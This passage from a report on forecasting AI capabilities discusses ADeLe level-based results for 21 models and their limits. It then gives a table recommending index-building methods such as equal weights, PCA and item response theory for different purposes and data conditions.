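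In an analysis of 21 models that combined the dimensions into ten groups, the best scores rose roughly linearly on almost all ten. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, AI overtook good students aged 13 to 14 on the seven groups that allowed a comparison. The leading models have since passed level 5 on all ten groups. For knowledge of an academic field, level 5 means material from graduate education or beyond, and for the amount of work in a task, it means at least 16 hours for a competent person.

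A threshold stated in these levels is much easier to interpret than one stated as an index value. But ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5, so its estimates for the strongest models are less reliable. It also leaves out images and tool use, and the 21 models include no Claude models. A forecast of office automation would need agentic tests as well as ADeLe.

### Which method to use

The right method depends on what the index is for and on how many models and scores the forecaster has. The table's second column covers cases with about ten independent models or fewer. If those few models also have many missing scores, the forecaster should run more tests before building an index.

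| Purpose | Few models | Many models, nearly full table | Many models, sparse table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank models | Equal weights, after grouping similar tests | Equal weights, with PCA weights as a check | Item response theory |
| Set a threshold for a job or a rule | A minimum score for each essential capability | Chosen weights plus minimum scores | Minimum scores, after filling the essential gaps with new tests |
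| Extrapolate general progress | An established index that covers more models | Equal and PCA weights, both fixed and backtested | Item response theory, with a fixed version of the index |
| Extrapolate towards a particular target | Chosen weights and a wide range of dates | Ridge regression or partial least squares, backtested against equal weights | An item response index, converted into the target score |
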